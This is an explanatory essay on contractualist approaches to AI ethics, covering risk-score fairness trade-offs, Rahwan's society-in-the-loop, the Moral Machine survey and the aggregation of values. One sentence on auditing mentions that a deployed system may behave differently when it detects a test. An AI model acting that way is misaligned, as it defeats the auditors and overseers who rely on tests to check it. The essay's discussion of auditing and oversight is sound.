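# Contractualist frameworks for AI ethics: society-in-the-loop and deliberative order ethics

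## Why AI trade-offs raise the question of agreement

Contractualist frameworks for AI ethics treat the ethical problems of AI as conflicts between the values and interests of the people a system affects, and are used to find a settlement those people could accept. Iyad Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, developed one called society-in-the-loop between 2016 and 2018. He seeks agreement across a whole society, supported by tools that measure what its members value. Johann Jakob Häußermann and Christoph Lütge proposed another, deliberative order ethics, in 2021. They build on order ethics, a German school of business ethics that resolves moral conflicts by changing the rules of competition. They want firms and affected groups to deliberate until they find rules that benefit them all.

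A stakeholder is any person or group that builds, uses, pays for or is affected by an AI system. Stakeholders disagree over trade-offs, which are choices that advance one value or group but set back another. Better engineering removes some trade-offs, but for arithmetic reasons it cannot remove those in the risk scores that many American courts use.

### Equal reliability, unequal error

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit a new crime. Suppose a hypothetical score sorts defendants into high and low risk and performs equally well in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 80% of those it flags as high risk reoffend (its precision, or positive predictive value), and it flags 80% of those who reoffend (its detection rate). The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of members who reoffend, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

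In group A, then, 500 people will reoffend and the score flags 400 of them. Because those 400 must be 80% of all flags, there are 500 flags, 100 of them wrong. Group A has 500 people who will not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 20%. In group B, 200 people will reoffend and the score flags 160 of them. The same precision implies 200 flags, 40 of them wrong, but group B has 800 people who will not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 5%. People in group A who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as their counterparts in group B, although nobody has biased the score against group A.

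Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general relation:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here *FPR* is the false positive rate, *p* the base rate, *PPV* the precision and *FNR* the false negative rate, which is one minus the detection rate. If both groups have the same precision and detection rate, only the factor *p*/(1−*p*) can differ, and it is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B.

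A designer can close the gap in false positive rates only by creating another disparity between the groups. If she cuts group A's false positive rate to 5% and keeps the precision at 80%, the score can make only 25 wrong flags and 100 right ones in that group, so it misses 400 future offenders instead of 100. If she instead lets group B's false positive rate rise to 20% and leaves detection unchanged, group B gets 160 wrong flags and 160 right ones. A flag is then right half the time in group B and 80% of the time in group A. Chouldechova leans towards unequal precision of this kind, at least in some cases.

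Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They required calibration, which means that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend in each group. They also required that the two groups have the same average score among people who will reoffend, and the same average score among people who will not. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. This is true whether a machine or a judge assigns the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about which condition to give up.

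Both papers grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It then checked 7,214 defendants for new offences over two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white and 28% of Black defendants had a low score. In a response quoted by ProPublica, Northpointe called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), accused ProPublica of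 faulty statistics, but ProPublica stood by its findings.

Much of the dispute was over which figure to look at. In ProPublica's own tables, precision was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, close to the equality Northpointe claimed. The recidivism rates in the data were 51% and 39% respectively, and Chouldechova showed that when these rates differ, any cut-off with equal precision must produce some imbalance in the errors. In The Washington Post (2016), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues wrote that the disagreement centred on "a subtle ethical question" about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

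Chouldechova considered a hypothetical policy in which defendants rated high-risk get the longest sentence in a permitted range and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the width of the range times the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a range of twelve months, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. She also warns that the data record arrests and charges, not crimes. American police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders in one group more readily than in another, the base rates that the formula depends on are wrong.

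*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports a study of 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting criteria together, and concludes that the impossibility theorems often overstate the practical consequences. Chouldechova's analysis similarly shows that a wide range of error rates becomes feasible once precision may differ between the groups by a few points. Kleinberg and colleagues did prove an approximate version of their theorem, but it is most restrictive as the tolerated gaps shrink towards zero. Tolerating small gaps therefore eases the conflict, but somebody still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable and which group is to bear it.

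Nor is there one right answer for all uses. For a decision to detain, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours equal false positive rates, since each false positive is a person detained needlessly; for a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter more. The groups may also want different measures, since equal error rates can benefit one group and equal precision another, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) infers that practitioners must choose explicitly which ethical trade-offs to make. It follows from the mathematics that someone must choose, but not that it should be practitioners. A statistician can estimate the burdens each option imposes, but it is hard to see what entitles her to decide who should bear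 them. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, counts trade-offs between notions of fairness among the things that society must resolve.

### Agreement as a justification

The idea that people must settle such matters among themselves has a long history. A social contract is an actual or imagined agreement among people that is meant to justify the rules they live under. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, social contract theory is distinctive because the justification comes from the agreement itself, not from an independent truth about which rules are correct.

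Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that life without government is so dangerous that people have reason to hand power to a sovereign who can enforce their bargains. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that a government is legitimate when it carries out the "general will" of its people, a phrase Rahwan borrows for algorithms. John Rawls revived the social contract tradition in 1971 with the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. David Gauthier dropped the veil. His bargainers know who they are and what they own, and they accept moral rules because each gains from cooperation. The economist James Buchanan also asked which rules would benefit everyone. He started from the arrangements people already have and placed them behind a thinner "veil of uncertainty". T. M. Scanlon tests a principle by asking whether anyone could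 reasonably reject it.

Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, assessed the governance of AI against the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. They found that it lacked enough accountability and participation, among other things, and that no single theory was sufficient to repair it. Part of the difficulty is that "agreement" means quite different things in these theories.

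The agreement may be actual or hypothetical. David Hume objected that an actual contract made by our ancestors does not bind us. Hypothetical contracts avoid this objection, but Ronald Dworkin argued that an agreement nobody made is no agreement at all. Defenders usually reply that a hypothetical contract is meant to test what people have reason to accept, not to bind them. The theorist asks what people would agree to if they were better informed or more impartial than they are. I think this defence works only if the imagined people are enough like the real ones.

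If a theory idealises the parties to an agreement too far, they may have no religious beliefs and so no interest in religious freedom, to take an example from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Their agreement would then be no help to a society of believers who disagree.

Theories also differ in what motivates the parties. Contractarianism, the tradition of Hobbes, Gauthier and Buchanan, holds that rules are justified if self-interested people would each gain by agreeing to them. In contractualism, associated with Scanlon and, on many readings, Rawls, rules must be justifiable to each person as a moral equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* treats the two as distinct, but many writers use "contractualist" for both. Häußermann and Lütge, for example, call their position contractualist, though it rests on the advantage of each party and most philosophers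 would call it contractarian.

Contractarianism and contractualism differ when one side has little to bargain with. Under contractarianism, a party must be able to contribute to cooperation or threaten it, and critics object that this leaves out people with severe disabilities and the global poor. Defendants awaiting a bail decision are not much better placed, since they have almost nothing that a court or a software company needs, but under contractualism they are still owed a justification.

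The last distinction concerns what the agreement has to achieve. Suppose employers and job applicants must choose among three rules for a hiring tool, and that we can score how well each side fares. The figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Employers | Applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Rule X | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Rule Y | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Rule Z | 7 | 6 | 13 |

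Rule X yields the largest total benefit but leaves the applicants worse off. Only rule Y passes the test of mutual advantage, which requires a rule to make every party better off by that party's own values. Maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, favors rule Z. Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would reason in this cautious way. John Harsanyi used a similar veil but had people assume an equal chance of being anyone, and he concluded that they would choose the highest average, which here means rule X. The veil alone is therefore not enough to decide between the applicants' 6 points and the employers' 18. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which translates moral theories into formulas, follows the cautious approach by modeling contractualism as a minimum over individuals, so a policy's score depends on how the worst-off person fares.

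Mutual advantage requires the least information. Computing a total requires adding the employers' points to the applicants', and maximin requires comparing the two sides' levels. Under mutual advantage, each party need only judge, by its own standards, whether it does better than before. This makes the criterion very attractive under reasonable pluralism, the assumption that reasonable people hold different values and that no shared ranking of those values can be presupposed. But it also makes the outcome depend heavily on the present situation. Rule Z would triple what the applicants have, yet the employers can veto it because they start from 10. Rawls complained that such bargaining gives "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier responded by restricting the starting point to exclude whatever a party gained by making others worse off. The parties could still argue for a long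 time about whether the employers' 10 points would survive that restriction.

Pluralism is also a problem for Rawls's veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, the parties all reason alike, so one person's choice can stand for everyone's and the contract has a definite result. Gerald Gaus objects that this removes the disagreement that made a contract necessary. If the parties keep their differing values, he argues, they may agree that several contracts are better than none but still rank them differently. Black and white defendants, judges and the residents of Broward County might all prefer some regulated score to an unregulated one but still disagree about whose errors to reduce first.

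Some method is then needed to choose among the acceptable settlements. One option is to measure what people value and how strongly, then compute a settlement from the results. Rahwan wants methods that evaluate AI against "quantifiable human values". Contract theorists have mostly been wary of this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no prominent theorist thinks an actual survey of attitudes settles what is justified, since people may be misinformed or partial when they answer. The other option is to have stakeholders exchange reasons, in the hope that they revise their demands and arrive at a rule each can accept. The outcome may then favor whoever argues best or can hold out longest. Rahwan and the proponents of deliberative order ethics disagree about whether people find a fair settlement by measuring what they value or by deliberating about it.

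## Society-in-the-loop: Rahwan's algorithmic social contract

Rahwan favours measurement, but he also allows for negotiation and for checks that systems keep to what people have agreed. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave an early account of the idea in a blog post of 23 June 2016, where he credited Rahwan with the phrase "society in the loop" and with many of the ideas (Ito, 2016). Rahwan published his own essay on Medium on 12 August 2016. His article appeared online in *Ethics and Information Technology* a year later and in print in 2018.

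Ito wrote mainly about training machines. Rahwan had just co-written a paper in *Science* that polled people about the decisions they wanted a self-driving car to make, and engineers might use such answers to train machines. Ito had also attended a meeting where some people proposed handing bail and parole decisions to machines. A philosopher and several clergy replied that having human judges mattered more to society than getting the correct answer. Ito thought their concern could be met either by keeping the judge and having the machine assist, or by having the public train the machine. He had doubts about the first option because people in medicine and aviation sometimes overrule a machine that is right, and because a judge might grow complacent and let the machine run the system.

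Rahwan goes further than public training. He wants stakeholders to reach an agreement, and he wants tools that turn the agreement into software and check the results.

### What a human in the loop can do

Engineers have studied human-in-the-loop control for decades. Rahwan takes his definition from Thomas Sheridan, a researcher on automation. In this definition, a computer runs the control loop by itself, repeatedly reading its sensors and acting on the process, while a human operator follows its reports and occasionally changes its instructions. Machine learning has its own versions. Anyone who marks an email as spam helps to correct the filter, and in one crisis service a counsellor works from a live display of messages that software has classified.

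The human in the loop notices misbehaviour and corrects it. In Rahwan's example, a credit system rejects an adult because somebody mistyped her age, and an employee sees from her photograph that the age is wrong. The human is also accountable. Somebody has to bear the consequences when a system harms people, which gives them a reason to prevent the harm. The accountable party may be a drone's operator or the programmers who spend years developing a car. Rahwan sees no alternative to holding humans accountable until someone finds a way to punish algorithms.

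Both jobs require an agreed standard. A pilot supervising an autopilot can recognise an error because everybody on board wants to land safely. A judge supervising a risk score can likewise catch a wrong date of birth, but she cannot catch an unfair false positive rate in the same way, because the parties to the COMPAS dispute disagreed about whether unequal false positive rates were an error at all. She takes a side whichever measure she equalises. Holding her accountable doesn't help much either, since people will blame her by different standards.

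### Adding a contract

Rahwan summarizes his remedy as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract," where SITL means society-in-the-loop and HITL means human-in-the-loop. Humans still oversee the system, using a standard set by agreement. He reserves the scheme for systems with broad effects, such as software that controls millions of cars, news filters that influence the political beliefs of millions of citizens, or algorithms that allocate labour and resources across an economy.

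Society must agree on how to trade off values, such as security and privacy, and on which stakeholders get the benefits and which bear the burdens. Settling one question does not settle the other. For example, people could agree on how much extra travel time a saved life is worth and still disagree about whether to save passengers or pedestrians.

Rahwan also wants stakeholders to identify fundamental rights that a system must respect, though he does not explain how these rights relate to trade-offs. If a right is a fixed limit, it rules out some options before bargaining starts, so whoever lists the rights has already decided much of the settlement.

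Rahwan is less clear about what kind of contract he has in mind. He presents Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Gauthier as part of one long development, although they disagree about what an agreement must achieve. Much of his account is evolutionary. On this account, helping relatives and returning favours cannot hold large groups together, so competition between groups led to central authorities that punish people who do not cooperate. This may explain why people have governments, but it does not show that any particular division of burdens is fair.

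Rahwan's justification is closer to democratic theory. Citizens tell a government what they expect through votes, polls, civil society and the press. They judge the results and can replace the people in charge. Rahwan wants similar channels between the public and algorithms that act as "sovereigns" over parts of people's lives, whether or not a government operates those algorithms.

The analogy is weakest in how people can replace those in charge. The residents of a city cannot remove the managers of a company whose cars drive through it the way voters can remove a minister. They need a regulator with power over the company, and Rahwan calls for government regulation as well as industry standards.

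Accountability is also less clear when a whole society is in the loop. Ito wondered whether a public with enough control over a self-driving car might accept responsibility for the damage it causes, easing the manufacturer's product liability problem. But Rahwan wanted a person to be accountable because someone who will suffer for a mistake has an incentive to avoid it. If liability passes to the public, the manufacturer loses some of that incentive, and no single member of the public gains much of it.

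### Three gaps and the tools for them

Rahwan describes three gaps between present practice and a working loop. For each he lists efforts that may help.

| Gap | What is missing | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Articulating values | Public expectations in a form that engineers can build to | Value-sensitive design, crowdsourcing, sentiment analysis |
| Quantifying externalities and negotiating trade-offs | Estimates of the harm to outsiders, and a way to decide how much is acceptable | Social choice, hypothetical contracts |
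| Verifying compliance | Descriptions of a system's behaviour that ethicists and lawyers can check | Journalists, auditors, oversight programs |

According to Rahwan, legislators, lawyers and ethicists are skilled at spotting a moral hazard or a threat to someone's rights, but they cannot always express their objection in terms that a designer can use. Value-sensitive design, a family of methods for building ethical values into technology, might help them do this. Crowdsourcing reaches far more people, as in the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars that Rahwan helped to build. Sentiment analysis requires no survey, because researchers run software over social media posts to estimate how people react when, for instance, an AI system violates a moral norm. This method misses harms that people have not noticed, such as when a car's software shifts risk onto a pedestrian without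 her knowledge.

That shifted risk is an externality, a harm that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Rahwan compares the problem with setting a speed limit. A lower limit makes the road safer but trips longer. A limit of zero would prevent accidents but also make driving impossible, so regulators keep learning and adjusting until they reach a balance that society is comfortable with. Software for a car involves many more design choices than a speed limit, and their effects are harder to trace. If the software learns from experience, it may also drift away from the balance its programmers intended.

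Rahwan suggests two ways to negotiate such trade-offs. One is social choice, which would combine people's preferences through a voting rule or similar procedure. The other is a hypothetical contract, for which his example is Derek Leben's proposal that a car should follow the maximin choice of people who do not know whether they are passengers or pedestrians. Both approaches need estimates of who would suffer what, which would have to come from the tools for verifying compliance. An auditor can run traffic simulations both before and after the parties negotiate to see who bears the risk.

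Rahwan doubts that reading source code is a good way to check compliance, because discrimination often arises from the interaction between an algorithm and its data. He wants observers to judge algorithms by their behavior, as people judge one another. He cites Latanya Sweeney, who showed that web searches for names common among African Americans could bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Professional auditors could run such tests routinely, for instance by submitting sample applications to a job-matching algorithm. They would have to keep monitoring a system after it goes into use, since it may behave differently when it detects a test.

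Amitai and Oren Etzioni went further and proposed oversight programs, algorithms that monitor other algorithms. Rahwan imagines one that measures a news filter's bias in real time and raises an alarm when the bias exceeds a threshold. Somebody still has to define bias and choose the threshold, so the program is useless until the first two gaps are closed.

### Passengers and pedestrians around the loop

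Rahwan returns several times to how risk is divided between people in self-driving cars and pedestrians. Because passengers own the cars or pay to use them, a manufacturer may put passengers' safety first and leave pedestrians with more of the risk. A hypothetical city illustrates what the loop would have to do. It has 600,000 residents who travel by car and 400,000 who travel on foot, and engineers can give the cars one of three settings.

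| Arrangement | Yearly deaths per 100,000 car travellers | Yearly deaths per 100,000 pedestrians | Total deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 8 | 92 |
| Setting A | 2 | 7 | 40 |
| Setting B | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Setting C | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The loop starts with what residents expect of the cars. A survey might find that they want every life to count equally and also want to be safe in their own cars. Auditors then run simulations to estimate the figures in the table, and the residents have to choose.

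All three settings make both groups safer than they are with human drivers, so all three pass the test of mutual advantage, and another criterion is needed to choose between them. If residents vote for their own safety, the 60% who travel by car will choose setting A. Minimizing total deaths favors setting B, and maximin behind a veil of ignorance favors setting C. Rahwan lists voting methods and hypothetical contracts as ways to negotiate but does not select one, although in this city the choice of method determines whether 28, 20 or 16 pedestrians die each year.

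Suppose the residents settle on C. A regulator writes it into a standard, the manufacturers program their cars to meet it, and auditors test the cars in simulated traffic and then monitor them on real roads. The auditors should expect 16 pedestrian deaths a year under setting C, and 20 if the software drifts towards setting B as it learns. But if deaths occur independently of one another, chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 16 up or down by about 4, so a single year with 20 deaths proves very little. The auditors would need about four years of counts before the excess reached twice the usual variation. They could detect drift sooner by counting near misses, if someone had first established how near misses relate to deaths.

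The auditors' findings go back to the residents, who may have changed their minds in the meantime. Rahwan accepts that this process takes time. He compares it to public feedback on legislation, which is much slower than an operator's corrections to a machine. He expects progress in data science to shorten the delay between finding a problem and changing the policy. He is probably right about common harms, such as biased advertisements, but the delay for fatal accidents depends on how often they happen, so better analysis can shorten it only to a limited extent.

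### What the public can settle

Rahwan takes up an old objection to the loop's reliance on public judgment. In *The Phantom Public*, written in the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". No lay person can be fully informed about every question of policy. Even experts are lay people outside their own field, so a specialist in medicine has no special insight into monetary policy. Lippmann therefore gave the public the smaller role of checking the use of state power. To do this, the public would rely on experts and journalists who disagree with one another and present their assessments in digestible form.

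Rahwan finds much merit in this but thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's second role, which is to shape moral values and norms. Experts can influence these by supplying facts, such as the benefits of exercise or recycling, but they cannot dictate them. Experts therefore cannot run the loop alone, since a society's values determine what counts as good performance by experts or algorithms.

The reply works as a defence of public influence over ends. It suggests that engineers should estimate what each setting would do and the public should say which result it prefers. But Lippmann's list also contains "bargain" and "settle", and a contract requires both. A public may hold firm norms about protecting pedestrians without having agreed how much additional risk passengers should accept for their sake. To agree on that, people need to understand the estimates fairly well, which Lippmann thought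 they could not do.

Technology can also change the norms by which people judge it. Rahwan notes that these changes are sometimes irreversible, and he cites the effect of smartphones and the internet on expectations of privacy. News filters are a harder case because they influence the beliefs of the citizens who are supposed to evaluate them. If people become content with a filter after years of using it, their contentment is weak evidence that they would have agreed to it at the start.

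### Who convenes the parties

Rahwan does not say who should bring the stakeholders together, or what happens if they fail to agree. The second omission matters because whoever decides what happens without an agreement has considerable power over the contract. Suppose that in the invented city human drivers stay on the road until the parties settle. Both groups then lose by holding out, and car travellers lose more, since any of the settings would cut their risk by at least six deaths per 100,000. Pedestrians can use this to press for setting C. Now suppose instead that the manufacturer may sell cars with setting A until somebody stops it. Car travellers then already have the result they like best and have no selfish reason to negotiate.

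A government is the natural candidate to set the default and convene the parties, a role similar to that of Hobbes's sovereign. But manufacturers sell the same software in many countries, so no single government governs everyone it affects.

The tools for negotiation also differ in how much public participation they require. Residents must take part in a vote, but a programmer could apply Leben's maximin rule without consulting anybody, in which case society would not actually be in the loop. Rahwan calls his proposal a conceptual framework and ends with an appeal to build the institutions, so it would be unfair to fault him for not delivering a finished procedure. Without one, though, his framework cannot yet justify a rule in the way that contract theories do, because their justification depends on an agreement and he has not said what would count as reaching one.

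### The idea since 2018

Rahwan now directs the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The centre's description of society-in-the-loop, in the institute's *Sample Project*, raises the question of whether over-regulating adaptive systems may backfire, which he did not discuss in the article. He has since mostly studied how machines behave and what people think of them. None of the 2025 and 2026 journal articles in his publication list, the institute's *Iyad Rahwan*, has the social contract or negotiation in its title.

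Rahwan's work on behaviour grew out of the same conviction as his remarks on source code. In 2019 he brought together researchers from computer science, economics, psychology, biology and other fields, who argued that understanding AI systems requires behavioural scientists as well as the people who build them. He recalls this in Humanistischer Pressedienst's 2026 interview *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*.

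Society can still steer a new technology but knows little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, habits and institutions have formed around the technology and made it harder to steer. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose to escape this dilemma by putting people into controlled simulations of future technologies and measuring how they respond. They count their own surveys on self-driving cars as an example. Applied to society-in-the-loop, the method would let a society begin negotiating the social contract before manufacturers have sold anything.

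One weakness of the method, which the researchers acknowledge, is that people today may not respond as real users will. People often predict their own feelings badly, even in familiar situations. Rahwan and colleagues also say that such research has informed policy recommendations and legislation on self-driving cars, but that its influence is hard to assess because companies, and sometimes policymakers, are not open about how they use behavioural research. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether companies ever build the values that researchers have measured into their software.

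Two newer developments complicate the idea that society and the algorithm are on opposite sides of the loop. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists a 2026 article by Rahwan and others on "LLM pollution" in online behavioural research. A survey cannot show what the public values if language models fill it in. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, including Rahwan, 2026) describes a move from purely human societies to hybrid ones, where people interact, cooperate and compete with AI. If machines take part in social life, they will help shape the norms people are meant to judge them by.

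The group's most useful evidence on whose values should guide a system comes from research on welfare benefits, where AI can speed up decisions but may wrongly reject more eligible people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, first surveyed 987 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants saw 36 combinations of time saved and additional false rejections, and rated each from 0 (definitely wanting a public servant to decide) to 100 (definitely wanting the AI program). About half answered from their own point of view. Among the rest, claimants tried to answer as non-claimants would, and non-claimants as claimants would.

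On average, people who answered for themselves would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. But welfare claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale. Because claimants made up only 21% of those who answered for themselves, a simple average of everyone's answers is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' position and 4.7 points from the claimants'. The gap is modest, but a government that adjusted its system to the public average would still match the preferences of people who do not depend on the system more closely than those of people who do.

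Dong and colleagues ran a second study in Britain with 1,462 people, about half of them claimants, and paid participants for accurate guesses about the other group's willingness to use AI. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses showed no significant error. Telling participants that rejected claimants could seek redress did not significantly change their preferences. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants cared about accuracy to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

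These findings bear on hypothetical contracts as well as on polls. Behind a veil of ignorance, a person has to judge what a rule would mean for her in every position she might occupy, and the non-claimants misjudged the claimants' position even when offered money for accuracy. Dong and colleagues conclude that policy meant to support vulnerable groups may need to look beyond popular opinion and include minority voices. They have shown that claimants want something different, but survey results cannot settle whether a government should count claimants' answers equally, give those answers extra weight or grant claimants a veto.

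## Measuring people's values and voting on them

A government needs welfare claimants' answers in a form it can add up before it can decide how much weight to give them. Rahwan and other computer scientists have built tools that infer from a person's choices how much she cares about each feature of a situation, then combine everyone's results into one decision using methods from social choice theory.

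### The Moral Machine

Rahwan and his collaborators launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016 and later offered it in ten languages. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice would kill one group and spare another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories, and reports that over 2.3 million people took part.

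Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random. The other twelve covered six factors, with two dilemmas each for the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number. In these twelve, the software also randomly varied three more factors: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

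Because the software varies the other factors at random, they balance out over many dilemmas, and researchers can estimate the effect of one factor by subtraction. If visitors faced 1,000 dilemmas with young people on one side and elderly people on the other, and spared the young in 745 and the elderly in 255, the difference in the probability of being spared would be 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect, and Awad and colleagues report 0.49 for age. The three strongest preferences were for sparing the young, sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives. Weaker preferences favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. The preference for pedestrians over passengers, which bears most directly on how a city should program its cars, was also weak.

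An effect of 0.49 could come from very different publics. Every visitor might favour the young about three times in four, or three quarters of visitors might always spare the young while a quarter always spare the elderly. Or half might always spare the young while the other half ignore age and so split their choices evenly. In that case, half the public wants cars to treat all ages alike, and an official who read the figure as a general wish to favour the young would be badly mistaken. Individual records are little help in telling these publics apart, because a visitor who completed one session saw only two dilemmas designed around age.

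The website also gave users no way to answer that age should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the original format had produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. Their objection applies to choices between kinds of people, such as rich and poor or young and old, but not to the preference for saving more lives.

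The large sample makes chance error tiny (the standard error of the age effect is 0.0008), but it cannot correct for who chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their visitors may not match the populations of their countries, and say they are arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. An elderly pedestrian who never goes online runs the same risk from those cars but had no say. The researchers defend the data by pointing out that differences between countries follow known cultural patterns, which is good evidence that the answers are not noise. But visitors from Japan could differ from visitors from Canada in the expected way and still be unrepresentative of people in Japan.

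The researchers calculated the nine effects separately for 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, and grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories France has governed. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. A car that followed the global average would therefore give age too much weight for people in the Eastern cluster and too little for those in the Southern one.

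In countries with more economic inequality, respondents showed a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who experience inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences, or that a society's norms about equality may affect both its level of inequality and its members' preferences. This is awkward for a social contract, because poor people might reasonably object to the inequality itself, and using a survey that reflects it would give their lives less weight.

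### Putting a price on a trade-off

Researchers can ask people about their values directly instead of inferring them from choices. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) proposed that a society set numerical exchange rates between harms, such as "using one gallon of gasoline is as bad as creating *x* bags of landfill trash". Officials could use the rates to set taxes on harmful activities, or to work out when to replace an old car with a more efficient one. The obvious way to find *x* is to ask many people and take the median answer.

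Using the median gives people no reason to lie about their values. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla think that clearing a plot of forest is as bad as creating 4, 2 and 3 containers of trash, respectively. If the organisers averaged the answers, Ana could report 7 instead of 4 and raise the group's rate from 3 to her preferred 4. Under the median, the rate stays at 3 however much she exaggerates.

Difficulties begin when people compare three harms instead of two. If clearing a plot of forest is as bad as burning two tanks of gasoline, and burning one tank is as bad as creating one container of trash, then clearing a plot should be as bad as creating two containers of trash. In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each follow that rule.

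| | Tanks of gasoline per plot of forest | Containers of trash per tank | Containers of trash per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The group's tradeoffs are inconsistent, because 2 × 1 is not 3, even though each of the three people has consistent views. Averaging the answers doesn't help here, since the averages are 2, 2 and 3, and 2 × 2 is not 3.

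Firms could exploit the incoherence if a regulator let them make up for one harm by reducing another at the median rates. A firm that cleared a plot of forest would owe a cut of three containers of trash, but it could convert that debt into two tanks of gasoline and then into two containers of trash, a third less than it originally owed. The organisers could prevent this by asking only two of the three questions and calculating the last rate, but the exchange rate between forest and trash would then depend on which question they left out. A plot would equal two containers if they left out the comparison of forest with trash, and three if they left out either of the others.

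In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues studied rules for finding the coherent set of rates closest to everyone's answers. They single out a rule that measures closeness on a logarithmic scale, on which doubling a rate is as large a change as halving it. In the example above, if we add up the distances over all three people and all three rates, Ben's view and Carla's are equally close, so the rule removes the incoherence but doesn't settle their disagreement. The researchers justify such rules as ways to estimate a true rate from imperfect answers. That makes sense if everyone is estimating the same fact, such as how much carbon dioxide a gallon of gasoline releases, but it is much less convincing if Ana simply values forests more than Ben does.

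A related problem arises when organisers divide a harm into parts. Conitzer and colleagues imagine that everyone agrees a unit of gasoline adds one unit of global warming and one unit of energy dependence. One voter thinks the warming is as bad as two units of trash and the dependence as bad as one. Another thinks the reverse, and a third puts both at one. The median for each part is one, which makes gasoline as bad as two units of trash. But two of the three voters put the total at three, so asking about gasoline as a whole would have given a median of three. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that whoever decides how to break up an activity can significantly influence the result. Designers of any values survey have this power, and those of the Moral Machine used it when they chose nine factors, including social status.

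### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People with consistent preferences can form a group whose preferences are inconsistent, a problem known long before crowdsourcing. Suppose three residents of a city rank three possible settings for its self-driving cars. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

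In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings entirely avoids this kind of trouble. He considered rules that accept any combination of individual rankings of three or more options and always return a complete and coherent group ranking. He imposed two modest conditions on them. First, if everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too. Second, the group's ranking of X against Y may depend only on how individuals rank those two options. The only rules that meet all these requirements make one person a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

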